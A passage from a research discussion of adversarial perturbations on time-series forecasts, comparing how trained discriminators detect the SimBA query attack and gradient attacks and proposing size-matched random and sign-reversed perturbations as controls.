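Sokerin and colleagues found some evidence that randomness makes an attack harder for a trained discriminator to detect. They had much more trouble training discriminators to recognise the query attack SimBA than gradient attacks, and they suggest that SimBA's changes are too random to leave a recognisable pattern. But their version of SimBA alters one reading at a time, whereas the gradient attacks alter all of them at once, so the amount of change differs as well as the pattern.

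None of these studies runs the same detector on adversarial and random perturbations of equal size. A researcher could do this simply by taking a perturbation computed under a 10% budget, randomising the direction of each change while keeping its size, and running a detector on both versions and on the clean series. If the detector caught both versions equally often, size would be the more likely explanation, whereas a large difference in detection rates would point to pattern.

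Reversing the sign of every change would give a further comparison. The reversed perturbation has the same size and smoothness as the original and stays within the same relative budget, but to first order it improves the forecast. A detector that flagged both equally often would be responding to the perturbation's size and shape rather than the harm it does.
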